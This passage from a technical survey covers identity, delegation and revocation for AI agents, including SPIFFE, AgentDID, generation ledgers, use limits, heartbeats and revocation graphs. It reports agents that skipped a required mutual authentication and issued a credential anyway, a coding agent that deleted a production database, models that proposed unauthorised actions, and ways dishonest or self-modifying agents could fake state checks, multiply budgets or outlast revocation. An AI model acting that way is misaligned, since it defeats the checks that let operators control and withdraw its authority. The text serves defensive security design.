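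A SPIFFE identity is better evidence than a DID because someone other than the agent has checked what is running. SPIFFE also requires servers, registrations and a certificate authority. Prakash considers it too slow for short-lived agents but gives no measurement, while Otsuka and colleagues say it suits thousands of short-lived instances running at once. They also report that the payments company Block uses it in production with OAuth. SPIFFE is probably the most mature option for agents inside one company.

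SPIFFE's certificates identify the program around the model. Otsuka and colleagues write that these certificates authenticate the container "and not the content", so an agent that has just taken in a hidden instruction keeps the same valid certificate. If the research agent and its sub-agent are two conversations inside one process, SPIRE can't distinguish them, so they need separate keys and tokens.

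### When a model runs the security procedure

In the Berlin prototype, Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues tested what happens when language models carry out the identity checks themselves. They built two domains with two agents each, using different agent software in each domain. The agents' DIDs were on a public test ledger run by the province of British Columbia. New agents started with a basic credential from their own domain and used it to obtain a richer one that stated their role. They could then use this second credential to authenticate to agents in the other domain.

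Ordinary software tools made and verified the signatures. The models did everything else by following a plain-language prompt that described the steps, deciding what to send, which tool to call and when the procedure was complete. The researchers used OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, and ran each model 100 times on the procedure inside each domain and 10 times on the cross-domain procedure.

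Results varied widely. Agents with GPT-4.1 nearly always succeeded in one domain and across domains, but had a low success rate in the other domain, even though the prompts were largely the same. Some agents again requested data they already had. Others authenticated and then waited indefinitely instead of taking the next step. In several runs, the model dropped or misspelled a field in a credential while passing it along, so the signature no longer matched.

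These failures were inconvenient but safe, since nobody gained access. In one run out of more than 800, however, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that checking one side was enough. They issued the credential even though the prompt required both sides to authenticate. Signatures protect a credential from careless copying, but they don't prevent a model from skipping the authentication check.

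Newer models would probably complete the procedure more often, but there is little reason to use a model for it. The procedure is a fixed sequence of steps that ordinary code can follow every time, and using a model made it slow as well as unreliable. Looking up DIDs and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time, and model calls took nearly all the rest. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move credential handling into ordinary code. The model would still decide when to start a conversation and whether to share a credential, and would interpret claims written in plain language.

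Subramanian and Sengupta propose a similar separation in their September 2026 design for identity-verified capability tokens. Each token is bound to its holder's identity, and a wallet outside the model's context holds the keys and credentials. In the safest arrangement they describe, the wallet sends a presentation directly to the service and reports to the agent only whether it passed, so the model never sees the credential and can't misspell it. The wallet also returns the same message for every refusal, so that an attacker can't learn its rules by trial and error. The proposal contains no measurements.

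### AgentDID's tests of an agent's current state

AgentDID gives each agent two keys. The agent uses an operational key for everyday signatures, while its controller keeps an administrative key that can change the DID document. An intruder who takes over the agent can act in its name but can't lock the controller out of the identity.

A credential describes the agent as it was when the issuer checked it, so Xu and colleagues add two tests at the time of use. In the readiness probe, the verifier sends fresh text and a deadline. The agent has to summarise the text, get the date from one tool and compute a hash of the text with another. In the context check, both agents hash their record of the conversation so far and compare the results, which should reveal whether either has lost its memory of the task.

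Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain, and the whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds. That total stayed roughly constant whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs ran the procedure at once. The delay might be acceptable before a large purchase, but not before every search a sub-agent makes.

Xu and colleagues offer a proof that an agent can't fake its state, except with negligible probability. For the context check, they argue that a false answer would require either a forged signature or two conversations with the same hash. But a dishonest agent has its own signing key, so it can save a transcript, hash it correctly and sign the hash even if the model that will do the work has never read the transcript. The probe has a similar gap, because an agent could forward the questions to a more capable agent and sign the answers. The tests are useful for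 finding broken or overloaded agents, but provide much weaker evidence about agents that cheat.

### Updates, copies and rollbacks

An agent can keep the same key while everything that determines its behaviour changes. Its operator may switch to a new model, rewrite its instructions or add a tool, and the agent's signatures will still verify. This can make old credentials misleading. For example, an AgentDID credential may record that an agent scored 0.785 on the AgentBench benchmark. If the operator replaces the model the next day, the credential's signature will still be valid even though the score was measured with the old model.

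One remedy is to include a hash of the model in the DID document, so that changing the model invalidates the identity. But Ramil and colleagues point out that all copies of a model share its hash, so the hash can identify a release but not an individual agent. An operator who rents a model through an online service usually can't compute the hash at all. And a published hash doesn't prove which model is running, since a dishonest operator could publish the hash of an approved model and run another.

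Ramil and colleagues therefore propose comparing an agent's behaviour with its declared properties. In their example, an agent whose model supposedly answers within 200 milliseconds takes 220, and the mismatch triggers a warning. But a busy server could cause the same delay, and a tampered model that behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input would pass the check.

If an agent's key is stored in ordinary software, copying the agent also copies the key, and an enforcement point can't distinguish the copy from the original. Even if the key is in hardware, two processes on the same machine may both get signatures from it. Giving each new copy its own key and token makes it possible to tell the copies apart, but doesn't settle how much authority each should receive.

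*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines this question for agents that rewrite their own code. New versions can multiply a budget, as the five children did in the earlier example. If an agent may spend 100 units and its two improved versions each get the same permission, together they can spend 200. The versions can also combine permissions, with one reading confidential data and the other sending it outside.

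Rolling an agent back to an earlier version can have a similar effect. If the agent has used 40 of the 100 units in its budget and the operator restores yesterday's files, a system that identifies agents by their code may treat it as yesterday's agent and give it the full 100 units again, perhaps along with a permission that someone has since withdrawn.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to treat every version as a new generation, even if its code is identical to an older one. A ledger outside the agent's control gives each generation a new number and records its parent, its permissions and its remaining budget. This ledger can be an ordinary database. It applies these rules:

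- **Replacement:** the old generation loses its authority in the same step that activates the new one, so a crash can't leave both active.
- **Fork:** the old generation stops, and its successors divide what is left. With 60 units remaining, two successors might get 35 and 25.
- **Rollback:** the restored version counts as a new successor. It can receive at most the 60 units that remain, and needs fresh approval.
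- **Withdrawal:** cancelling a generation's authority also cancels that of all its descendants, including any that are offline at the time.

Someone outside the agent's control has to approve each new generation, because an agent that could approve its own changes could make any change it liked. In this scheme, an unregistered copy that kept using the old identity would draw on the same balance as the original. Their combined spending would stay within the budget, but the ledger wouldn't show which of them had spent the money.

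The prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases through both of its interfaces, and behaved correctly in 16 simulated crashes and 32 races between competing requests. Zhu and Wang also applied it to a change made by the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. Like the 600 attacks on AIP, these are conformance tests. The prototype does not check signatures or whether a caller holds the right key, so a real deployment would need to add proof of possession. The guarantees also assume that every important action passes through the ledger, but an agent with an ordinary password for an outside service could bypass the ledger when using that service.

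All this would be excessive for a tool that only serves searches, but it makes more sense for agents that can spend money or start copies of themselves. Most delegation chains have no equivalent, because a token identifies its holder by a key and doesn't record which version of the agent is using it.

### What a stable identifier reveals

An identifier that lets services recognise a trustworthy agent also lets them track it. If a personal assistant uses the same DID with an airline, a hotel and a clinic, the three can compare records and learn a lot about its user, even if none of them has the user's name. Delegation chains create the same risk. If an orchestrator signs every chain with the same key, the tools it reaches can link all its tasks.

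The choice of DID method also affects privacy. Each time a verifier fetches a `did:web` document, the website's host can see who is asking about the agent and when. On a public ledger, anyone can read the permanent record of when an agent was registered and when its keys changed. A verifier can resolve a `did:key` name without contacting anyone.

Subramanian and Sengupta would give the assistant a different DID for each service. Services could still link those DIDs if the assistant showed the same credential everywhere, because an ordinary signature is a unique string that they could match. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore recommend BBS, a signature scheme that lets a holder reveal selected parts of a credential along with a fresh proof that the issuer signed them. Two such proofs have nothing in common except the facts they reveal. The airline could confirm that the user belongs to its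 loyalty programme, and the hotel that the stay is a business trip, without being able to match the two visits. The revealed facts can still identify the user if they are unusual enough.

An agent's disclosures can still be linked if they all include the same identifier, even when the agent chooses which attributes to reveal. Ramil and colleagues let an agent withhold most of its attributes, but every profile it presents includes its DID, and in their example the agent uses one DID in both finance and shipping. AgentDID has the same weakness, and Xu and colleagues leave privacy to future work.

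Privacy here conflicts with accountability. An agent that uses a new identifier for every service can't build a reputation, and an operator whose agent behaves badly can discard the identifier. A reasonable compromise is to keep a stable, public identity for the operator and give the agents temporary keys, with a credential that links each key to the operator. Services would then know whom to hold responsible, and an operator with many customers would reveal little about any one of them. Someone who runs an agent at home doesn't get this protection, because the operator and the user are the same person.

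## Expiry, use limits and the delay before a withdrawal takes effect

Suppose the user cancels the briefing at 10:03, but the sub-agent's token doesn't expire until 10:07. An enforcement point that checks the token offline will still find it valid, because the cancellation didn't change the token. Subramanian and Sengupta write that revocation is "extremely hard or even impossible" for tokens that services check purely offline. The token will keep working until it expires or someone notifies the enforcement point of the cancellation.

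Checking with the issuer on every call would reveal a withdrawal almost at once, but it would also slow each call. Subramanian and Sengupta consider this delay acceptable in most cases, although it grows with the length of the chain if the enforcement point has to check each token. Other methods check less often, so they let some calls through after a withdrawal.

### Expiry along a chain

Prakash relies almost entirely on expiry. The first version of AIP has no working revocation check, and Prakash instead prefers tokens that last less than an hour, or a few minutes for sub-agents. A child token can't outlast its parent, which is also the rule in Niyikiza's draft and in another Internet-Draft, the IETF's *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol* (2026).

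The sub-agent's token expires after five minutes, but any agent above it with a valid token can issue it another one, so the sub-agent may be able to search for longer than that. If the user cancels at 10:03 and the login server does nothing except stop issuing tokens, the time of the last possible search depends on which agents keep running.

| Who keeps issuing tokens after 10:03 | Last possible search |
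|---|---|
| Nobody | 10:07 |
| The research agent | 10:30 |
| The orchestrator | 11:00 |

The delay therefore depends on how long remains on the token that the withdrawing party itself issued. For the login server, that is the orchestrator's token, which has 57 minutes left. A short-lived token at the bottom of the chain shortens the delay only if the agents above it cooperate.

A token's lifetime is also hard to match to its task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a token may outlast its task or expire halfway through. Frequent requests for fresh approval tire users, who may then grant broad, long-lasting permissions.

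Clock errors shift a token's expiry. If the enforcement point's clock is 30 seconds slow, it accepts the token for 30 seconds too long. An agent that renews its token faces the opposite risk, that its permission will lapse earlier than it expects. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a design for supercomputers in which each machine counts its permission from the moment it sent the renewal request and subtracts a safety margin, so a slow reply can only make the machine stop early.

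Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay before a withdrawal takes effect, but make agents depend on the issuer again. A thousand agents need about three renewals a second in total with five-minute tokens, and 200 a second with five-second tokens. With five-second tokens, an issuer outage of more than five seconds stops all the agents. Tokens that last for a single call require as much contact with the issuer as asking it about every call.

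### How many calls get through

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, measures the delay in calls instead of minutes. The paper treats a token as a cached copy of a permission, which can go out of date as a processor's cached copy of a memory value can. If an agent makes *v* calls in each time step, the largest number it can make after a withdrawal is as follows:

- **Expiry:** *v* × *T*, where *T* is the token's lifetime. The worst case is a withdrawal just after the issuer signs the token. At 100 calls per step and a lifetime of 60 steps, 6,000 calls get through.
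- **Pushed revocation:** *v* × *d*, where *d* is the time a revocation message takes to arrive. With a delay of 5 steps, 500 calls get through.
- **Use limit:** *n*, if the token is good for *n* calls. An agent that has made *k* calls when the withdrawal comes has *n* − *k* left. It then has to ask the issuer for more, and the issuer refuses. With *n* = 50, at most 50 calls get through.

A fourth method, checking with the issuer every *c* steps, allows *v* × (*d* + *c*) calls. Only the use limit has a bound that doesn't depend on *v*. In the last minute before a token expires, a person making one request a second can make 60 requests, while an agent making 100 a second can make 6,000.

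### What a use limit costs

With *n* = 50, one call in 50 leads to a renewal, which Parakhin counts as an overhead of 2%. With *n* = 10, the overhead is 10%. These are percentages of requests, and the time lost can be much greater. In the calculation, a renewal takes one step, but at 100 calls per step an agent uses up 50 calls in half a step. If it waited for each renewal, it would spend two-thirds of its time waiting. It could request the next 50 calls early, but then it might have nearly 100 unused calls when the withdrawal comes.

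The 120-fold improvement over expiry, from 6,000 calls to 50, also comes from contacting the issuer 120 times as often. A token with a lifetime of half a step would have the same bound of 50 calls and need the same number of renewals. In both schemes, the worst case is the number of calls an agent can make between contacts with the issuer.

A use limit caps the number of calls, so the issuer doesn't have to predict how fast the agent will make them. Suppose an issuer expects one call per step and sets a lifetime of 50 steps. If hidden instructions then cause the agent to make 100 calls per step, it can make 5,000 calls before the token expires. A use limit of 50 would still stop it after 50 calls.

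For slow agents, expiry can be stricter than a use limit. A research agent that searches once every ten seconds needs more than eight minutes to make 50 calls, so a five-minute token stops it after 30. If a token has only a use limit and its agent goes idle, a thief could still use it months later. A token can carry both limits, which caps the number of calls at the smaller of the use limit, *n*, and the call rate times the token's lifetime, *v* × *T*.

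### Parakhin's three scenarios

Parakhin compared the four methods in a simulation. In each time step, agents make calls, the issuer processes withdrawals, and messages move through the network. Parakhin ran each method ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 120 runs.

- **Sales data:** one agent makes 100 calls in every step, and the issuer withdraws its permission at step 0.
- **Bank:** ten agents each have a 50% chance of acting in a step. An attacker compromises a payment agent, and the issuer withdraws a three-level chain at step 100. Tokens last 120 steps or 60 uses.
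- **Anomaly:** an agent jumps to 12 calls per step at step 50, and a monitor triggers the withdrawal. Tokens last 3,000 steps or 100 uses.

The table gives the average number of calls after the withdrawal, with the standard deviation between runs where there was any.

| Scenario | Push | Expiry | Periodic check | Use limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales data | 500 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 50 |
| Bank | 14.9 ± 3.2 | 29.9 ± 2.6 | 35.3 ± 2.9 | 32.3 ± 13.0 |
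| Anomaly | 108 | 2,950.8 ± 3.6 | 10.8 ± 3.6 | 16.0 ± 3.7 |

The sales results match the formulas exactly, and Parakhin takes this as proof that the bounds are exact. But the agent acts at a fixed rate and the program applies the same rules as the formulas, so the match mainly shows that the code is correct. The match for the periodic check also depends on changing the network delay from the scenario's 5 steps to 1. With a delay of 5 and a check every 23 steps, the bound would be 2,800 instead of the paper's 2,400.

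In the bank scenario, the use limit did slightly worse than expiry and varied far more. The timing favoured expiry, because the 120-step tokens had only 20 steps left when the withdrawal came. With use limits, each agent's remaining calls depended on how busy it had been, so quiet agents kept their permission for longer. The longest delay in a run averaged 37 steps, with a standard deviation of 21.6. Parakhin attributes the variation to agents at different levels of the chain running out of calls at different times as the withdrawal spreads. No agent exceeded its limit of 60.

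Expiry does poorly in the anomaly scenario because the token lasts 3,000 steps and the run lasts only 300, so the token can't expire during the run. The periodic check worked faster than the pushed message there because the agent's next check came within about two steps, while the message took ten to arrive.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites Parakhin's result as a strong argument for checking permission at every access, with use limits as the sound default. The simulation supports this for very fast agents, but the bank scenario suggests that for ordinary agents the choice of settings matters more than the choice of method.

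### Who keeps the count

In Parakhin's simulation, each agent counts down its own remaining calls and asks for renewal at zero. An agent under an attacker's control would skip the counting. The token can't keep the count either, because a signed record doesn't change when its holder presents it, so the enforcement point has to count the calls.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a gateway that sits in front of the tools and checks tokens. The gateway checks the token's signature and a current record of revocations and remaining calls.

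If eight enforcement points accept the same token and count separately, an agent with a limit of 50 can make 400 calls. The issuer could give each of them a share of about six, but the agent might then run out at one while the others still had calls left. A shared counter avoids both problems but requires a network request for every call. *KedgeFlow* (2026) tested such a counter on three copies of a database that agree on every update. A single-use permission stayed single-use even when several requests claimed it at once or an agent retried after an unclear result. The tests did not measure speed.

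*AGENTCAP* requires a child token's call limit to be no higher than its parent's. This rule applies to each token separately, so on its own it lets several children each use the full amount, as a budget ceiling does.

Even limiting a token to one call doesn't guarantee that an action happens only once, because an agent may retry a payment with a new token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) proposes recording the authorised action as well as the token, so that a new token for the same action doesn't permit a repeat.

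A few calls can also do all the damage. Parakhin acknowledges that a hijacked agent could choose the 50 most harmful calls, and that withdrawing a permission doesn't make an agent forget what it has read. With 20 results per search, 50 searches could return 1,000 contracts. The paper opens with a coding agent that deleted a production database. A deletion can take a single call, which any use limit would allow, so an enforcement point should check with the issuer before every call for actions like that.

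### When the message doesn't arrive

The bound for pushed revocation assumes that the message gets through. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They sent a signed revocation to two receivers, each meant to forward it to four tool gateways. Both receivers confirmed and stored the message, but the researchers blocked one from forwarding it. Of the 225 calls in the test, 112 were assigned to that receiver's four gateways, which allowed them all. The other four gateways refused every call, and all eight did so once the connection was restored.

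About half the calls got through, which reflects only the number of gateways cut off. The test doesn't show how often such faults happen. For a gateway that never receives notice of the withdrawal, the delay *d* has no upper limit, and only expiry stops the token. As Liu and colleagues note, no protocol can get new information to an unreachable gateway.

Sending revocation messages by a second route helps. Liu and colleagues modelled 1,000 gateways, with a fault or attacker suppressing a fifth of the deliveries. Pushed messages with a separate repair route let through an average of 0.9 calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly fetched a log of revocations. With half of the deliveries suppressed, pushing with repair still let through only 1.7 calls per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, which was more than the researchers' limit, compared with 6.0 for the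 log.

### Heartbeats

A gateway that hears nothing normally carries on. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, reverses this, so that an agent loses its permission unless its parent keeps renewing it. The parent does so by signing a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. With the recommended interval of ten seconds, the scheme works as follows:

1. The parent signs the number of the current ten-second interval and sends this heartbeat to its children.
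2. When a child makes a call, the enforcement point sends it a fresh challenge. The child signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat.
3. The enforcement point checks both signatures and confirms that the child's credential belongs to that parent. It needs the parent's public key, which it saved earlier, but no connection to the parent.
4. It refuses the call if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old.

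The heartbeat for the interval that starts at 10:04:00 works until 10:04:40. If someone shuts the parent down just after it signs that heartbeat, its children can continue for 40 seconds. In general, the delay is at most *W* + *h* + *ε*, where *W* is the permitted age of a heartbeat (30 seconds), *h* is the interval (10 seconds) and *ε* is the clock error. An enforcement point whose clock is 15 seconds slow could accept the children for 55 seconds. With synchronised clocks, Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

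Deochake describes this as a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on a one-hour token. Against a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. A renewable 40-second token would have the same delay as heartbeats, but each token would need its own renewal, while one heartbeat serves all of a parent's children.

In a test with five GPT-4o-mini workers and shorter settings, the workers made 48 calls in the 11.9 seconds after their orchestrator stopped, then none. With one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. The rate was about four calls a second in both cases, which again fits Parakhin's formula of rate times time. At that rate, even the full 40 seconds would allow about 160 calls, while a use limit of 50 per worker could allow 250.

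### When a healthy parent goes quiet

The enforcement point works offline, but the child agent has to stay in contact with its parent. If the connection between them fails for more than about 40 seconds, a healthy group of agents stops working, and the enforcement point can't distinguish the lost connection from a real withdrawal.

Occasional lost messages do little harm, since a child can miss three heartbeats in a row and keep working. In a simulation of 100 children, a 10% loss rate caused 0.15% of legitimate calls to be refused. Four losses in a row should happen only 0.01% of the time, and the difference probably comes from children that missed their first heartbeat and had no older one to use. This would affect five-minute sub-agents more than long-running ones.

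Long outages are a bigger problem, and two of the remedies lengthen the delay before a withdrawal takes effect. The parent can sign heartbeats for future intervals in advance, but these keep working after the parent stops signing new ones. The enforcement point can also accept older heartbeats, but allowing three extra intervals would raise the delay from 40 seconds to 70. Sending heartbeats by two independent routes doesn't lengthen the delay. Deochake also simulated agents that passed heartbeats on to one another. When each agent forwarded to three others, about 11% of the group received none, and with five, all the agents stayed connected.

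Heartbeats give no protection if a thief gets the parent's signing key, because the thief can keep producing them after the parent stops. Deochake recommends secure hardware for the key and accepts that cancelling a stolen one requires a message to every enforcement point. Deochake also suggests token lifetimes of around 24 hours, since heartbeats are supposed to take the place of expiry. A shorter lifetime would make a stolen key less useful.

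Two details of the scheme need repair. To withdraw a single child, the parent stops sending it heartbeats. But a heartbeat contains nothing specific to one child, so the excluded child could copy one from a sibling and pass every check. If agents forward heartbeats to one another, the excluded child may receive one anyway. The parent can also announce a shutdown with a heartbeat that has the highest possible interval number. The published checking procedure rejects only heartbeats that are too old, so a verifier that followed it exactly would accept this one indefinitely. In tests, Deochake's software did reject heartbeats from the future, and the written procedure should include this check.

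### Choosing between the methods

A lifetime of a few minutes is probably enough for searches that use few resources. Heartbeats suit large groups of agents that an operator may need to stop quickly, and use limits suit fast agents that call one tool through one enforcement point. An issuer can combine any of these with pushed messages, which usually arrive sooner, and keep expiry as a fallback. None of them undoes work that a service has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that a queued job can finish after its token has lapsed.

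| Method | Longest delay after a withdrawal | What the enforcement point keeps | Traffic | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The token's remaining lifetime | A clock | One renewal per token per lifetime | Agents work until their tokens expire |
| Check at every call | About one network round trip | Nothing | One request per call | All calls stop, or withdrawn tokens keep working, depending on the settings |
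| Periodic check | The interval between checks plus the network delay | The latest answer or list | One request per interval | The enforcement point relies on an old list or refuses all calls |
| Pushed revocation | The network delay, if the message arrives | A list of withdrawn tokens | One message per enforcement point, plus retries | Withdrawn tokens work until they expire |
| Use limit | *n* calls, however long they take | A count for each token, shared if several points accept it | One renewal per *n* calls, plus updates to any shared count | Agents work until they have used their *n* calls, if the count is local |
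| Heartbeats | 40 seconds plus clock error, with the recommended settings | The parent's public key and a clock | 168 bytes per child every ten seconds | Children cut off from their parent stop within about 40 seconds |

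## Revoking a delegation and confirming that it has stopped

An issuer that revokes a token before it expires has to get that information to every enforcement point that might accept it. The standard methods come from website certificates, logins and digital credentials.

### Lists, requests and events

A certificate revocation list is a signed file listing all the certificates an issuer has withdrawn. These files can grow too large to download often. A browser can instead ask about one certificate at a time, but this reveals to an outside party which site the user is visiting.

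*Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) is a W3C standard for revoking credentials that needs only one bit per credential. Each credential contains its position in a published list, and the issuer revokes the credential by changing the bit there from 0 to 1. A list has at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after compression if the issuer has revoked only a handful of credentials. Verifiers download the whole list, so the issuer can't see which credential they are checking. An agent can also attach a recent signed copy of the list to its request, so that the enforcement point can check the credential offline if it accepts a copy of that age. Issuers can also use a list for suspension, which is reversible, unlike revocation, and would suit an agent whose behaviour looks suspicious but may turn out to be harmless.

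*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) applies the same method to JWTs, including OAuth access tokens. The IETF has approved the specification, which was awaiting publication in November 2026. An enforcement point that used it for a delegation chain would have to look up every token in the chain, because revoking a token changes only that token's bit. If the orchestrator revokes the research agent's token, the sub-agent's entry still shows a valid token.

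*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request that an application can send to the authorisation server to invalidate one of its own tokens. Applications often have both an access token for using services and a refresh token for getting new access tokens. If the application revokes its refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same approval, provided it supports this. If the application revokes only an access token, the refresh token may remain valid, and the agent can use it to get another access token. Services that check tokens offline need to be notified of the revocation some other way. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes a request that would revoke all of a user's tokens at one server, for example after a security incident.

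Issuers can also push revocation notices to services. The OpenID Foundation (2025) has approved final standards for delivering security events and for describing changes to a login session. Its *OpenID CAEP 1.0* includes an event for a revoked session and covers "human or robotic users", so a company could use it for agents.

These methods can withdraw a token, a credential, a session or everything that belongs to one user, but they don't determine which other agents should stop as a result. Lodderstedt and colleagues let each server decide which related tokens to revoke.

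### Which agents should lose their permission

Suppose agents A and B have both authorised agent C to search the contracts, and C has passed part of the work to agent D. A then withdraws its grant. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) argue in *VERA* that C and D should both keep their permission, because C still has B's grant and D still has C's.

They define their rule with a graph G, in which each arrow is a delegation from one agent to another. Its roots are the trust anchors, and reach(G) is the set of agents that can be reached from a root by following the arrows. If someone withdraws a delegation e, the agents that should lose permission are:

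reach(G) minus reach(G without e)

Withdrawing a delegation cuts off the agents that had a route from a root before the withdrawal but have none after it. In the example, the root has authorised A and B, so A, B, C and D all have a route. Withdrawing the delegation from A to C cuts off no agents, because C and D still have a route through B. A program can find which agents are cut off by going through the graph twice, once with the delegation and once without it, and comparing the results.

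Simpler methods can revoke too much or too little.

| Case | Delegations | Withdrawn | Who should lose permission | Result of a simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared agent | Root to A and B; A and B to C; C to D | A to C | Nobody | A tree cascade removes C and D |
| Two organisations | Root to A; A to C; C to D, which belongs to another organisation | A to C | C and D | A cascade inside the first organisation removes only C |
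| Two withdrawals | Same as for the shared agent | A to C and B to C | C and D | Separate calculations remove nobody |

A tree cascade revokes the agent that received the withdrawn delegation and every agent below it. This works if each agent has only one parent, as in the Agent Passport System, but if two parents share an agent, withdrawing one parent's delegation also stops work that the other parent authorised.

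The opposite error can occur when a chain crosses between organisations, because many revocation systems cover only one organisation. An OAuth server, for example, revokes only tokens it issued. In the table's two-organisation case, the first organisation's server has a record of C but not of D, so D keeps its permission even though its only route to a root is gone.

A and B might also withdraw their grants at the same time. If two servers each check one withdrawal against the original graph, both find that C has another route, so neither revokes anything. The correct calculation removes both arrows before looking for routes. Handling the withdrawals in turn also works if the server updates the graph in between. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals on random graphs, and separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

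The researchers also tested VERA's rule with LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, producing 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegation decisions. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had several parents. The researchers then replayed withdrawals under different rules. In the 320 cases where the affected agent had another parent, VERA's rule always preserved the agent and a tree cascade always removed it. A tree cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of 1,960 withdrawals, and a cascade inside one organisation did so in 49.0%.

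The result for the 320 cases follows from the definitions, because a tree cascade always removes the agent that received the delegation. The percentages depend on workflows the researchers wrote themselves. They also examined 28 LangGraph applications by other developers and found that 31 of the 47 graphs had a step with several parents. This suggests that sharing is common, but an arrow between two steps in a program doesn't always represent a delegation of authority.

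VERA lets enforcement points check a revocation without asking a central server. The issuer sends a list of the agents that lose permission, together with a valid delegation chain for each agent that keeps it. Each agent's organisation signs a complete list of the delegations that the agent has accepted, so a dishonest issuer can't omit one to make the agent appear to have lost permission. With 2,000 agents, finding the affected ones took about 2 ms and checking the evidence took about 464 ms. An enforcement point checks the evidence once per revocation instead of at every call. VERA leaves it to other systems to deliver the revocation to enforcement points.

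VERA's formula assumes that any one valid route is enough to keep a permission. If a payment needs approval from both A and B, C should lose permission as soon as either withdraws, but under the formula C would keep it.

Niyikiza's token chains are stricter than VERA in another way. Because of the parent hash, revoking the briefing token stops the sub-agent even if someone else has also given the research agent permission for the same searches. VERA's rule would let the sub-agent continue. A user who cancels a task probably wants the stricter result, but VERA's rule suits a specialist agent that several departments share.

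### Why a record of current permissions is not enough

To apply VERA's rule, a system needs a record of who authorised whom. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why a list of current permissions can't replace this record. Suppose an organisation authorises agent 1, which authorises agent 2 to export some data. The organisation may also have authorised agent 2 directly. Both agents have permission with or without this direct grant. But if the organisation later withdraws agent 1's permission, agent 2 can export the data only if it has the direct grant.

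The number of these hidden differences grows quickly. Choi and colleagues consider a line of N agents in which the organisation authorises the first and each agent authorises the next. Someone could add up to N(N − 1)/2 direct grants that skip ahead, such as one from agent 1 to agent 4, without changing anyone's current permissions. Each added grant can affect permissions after some later series of revocations. With 10 agents, there are 45 such grants and therefore 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, combinations that give the same permissions now but can lead to different decisions later.

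Recording the grants takes little storage because each possible grant needs only one bit. Ten agents need 45 bits, and 1,000 agents need about 62 kilobytes. If a system discards grants that look redundant, it can't recover them when a revocation makes them matter. Allowing each agent only one parent would shrink the record further, but it would rule out the direct grant that lets agent 2 continue.

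A summary can lose the same information. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation. With the full history, the model got both answers right in 30 of 32 pairs. With a short summary, it could not get both right in any pair, because the two cases had identical summaries.

Models also make mistakes when they keep the record themselves. In another test, Qwen and Gemma models received events in batches and updated their own notes, which had a length limit. After a further revocation, they had to decide whether an action was still allowed. When given a correct ledger, Qwen answered 94 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma 88. When using their own notes, they answered only 57 and 61 correctly, even though a correct ledger would have fitted within the limit.

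Ordinary software should therefore keep the ledger and enforce it. In two sets of 128 runs, a Qwen model proposed eight unauthorised actions per set. All eight took effect when the system carried out whatever the model proposed, and none did when software outside the model checked the ledger before each action.

### Six stages from decision to effect

An issuer that revokes exactly the right delegations may still be unable to tell whether the agents have stopped. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, by Liu and colleagues, divides revocation into six stages, with gateways as the enforcement points.

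| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice |
| C4 | Every gateway has blocked the delegation and produced a receipt |
| C5 | No action under the delegation has taken effect during a stated period |

They count a revocation as complete only if C0 holds and C4 and C5 hold for every gateway on a fixed list. The intermediate stages show that the notice is making progress, but not that it has worked.

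The proof compares two runs with identical records up to C3. In one run, every gateway blocks the delegation. In the other, the connection between the receiver and one gateway fails, and a call through that gateway takes effect. A program that reads only the records up to C3 must give the same verdict on both. "Complete" would be wrong for the run with the failure, and "not complete" would fail to confirm the revocation that worked. To distinguish the runs, the program needs evidence from the gateways or their tools, or a guarantee that the failure can't happen, for example because gateways refuse all calls when they lose contact.

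Liu and colleagues produced this failure in their test with the blocked receiver, in which 112 of 225 calls got through after the receiver had stored the revocation. They ran the test on 16 cloud machines, and Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent the notice. They checked the storage itself and confirmed that all 112 calls had taken effect, creating 56 files and 56 database rows. The result was identical in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a separate set of machines. Keycloak treated the notice as delivered once the receiver had acknowledged it, so it had no notice left to resend.

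The calls in that experiment were scripted. For a more realistic test, the researchers had an agent choose its own calls on ten file and database tasks from the MCPMark benchmark. They ran each task twice under each condition and revoked the agent's permission after its first tool call.

| | Gateway blocks the delegation | Receiver stores the notice but does not forward it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
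| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

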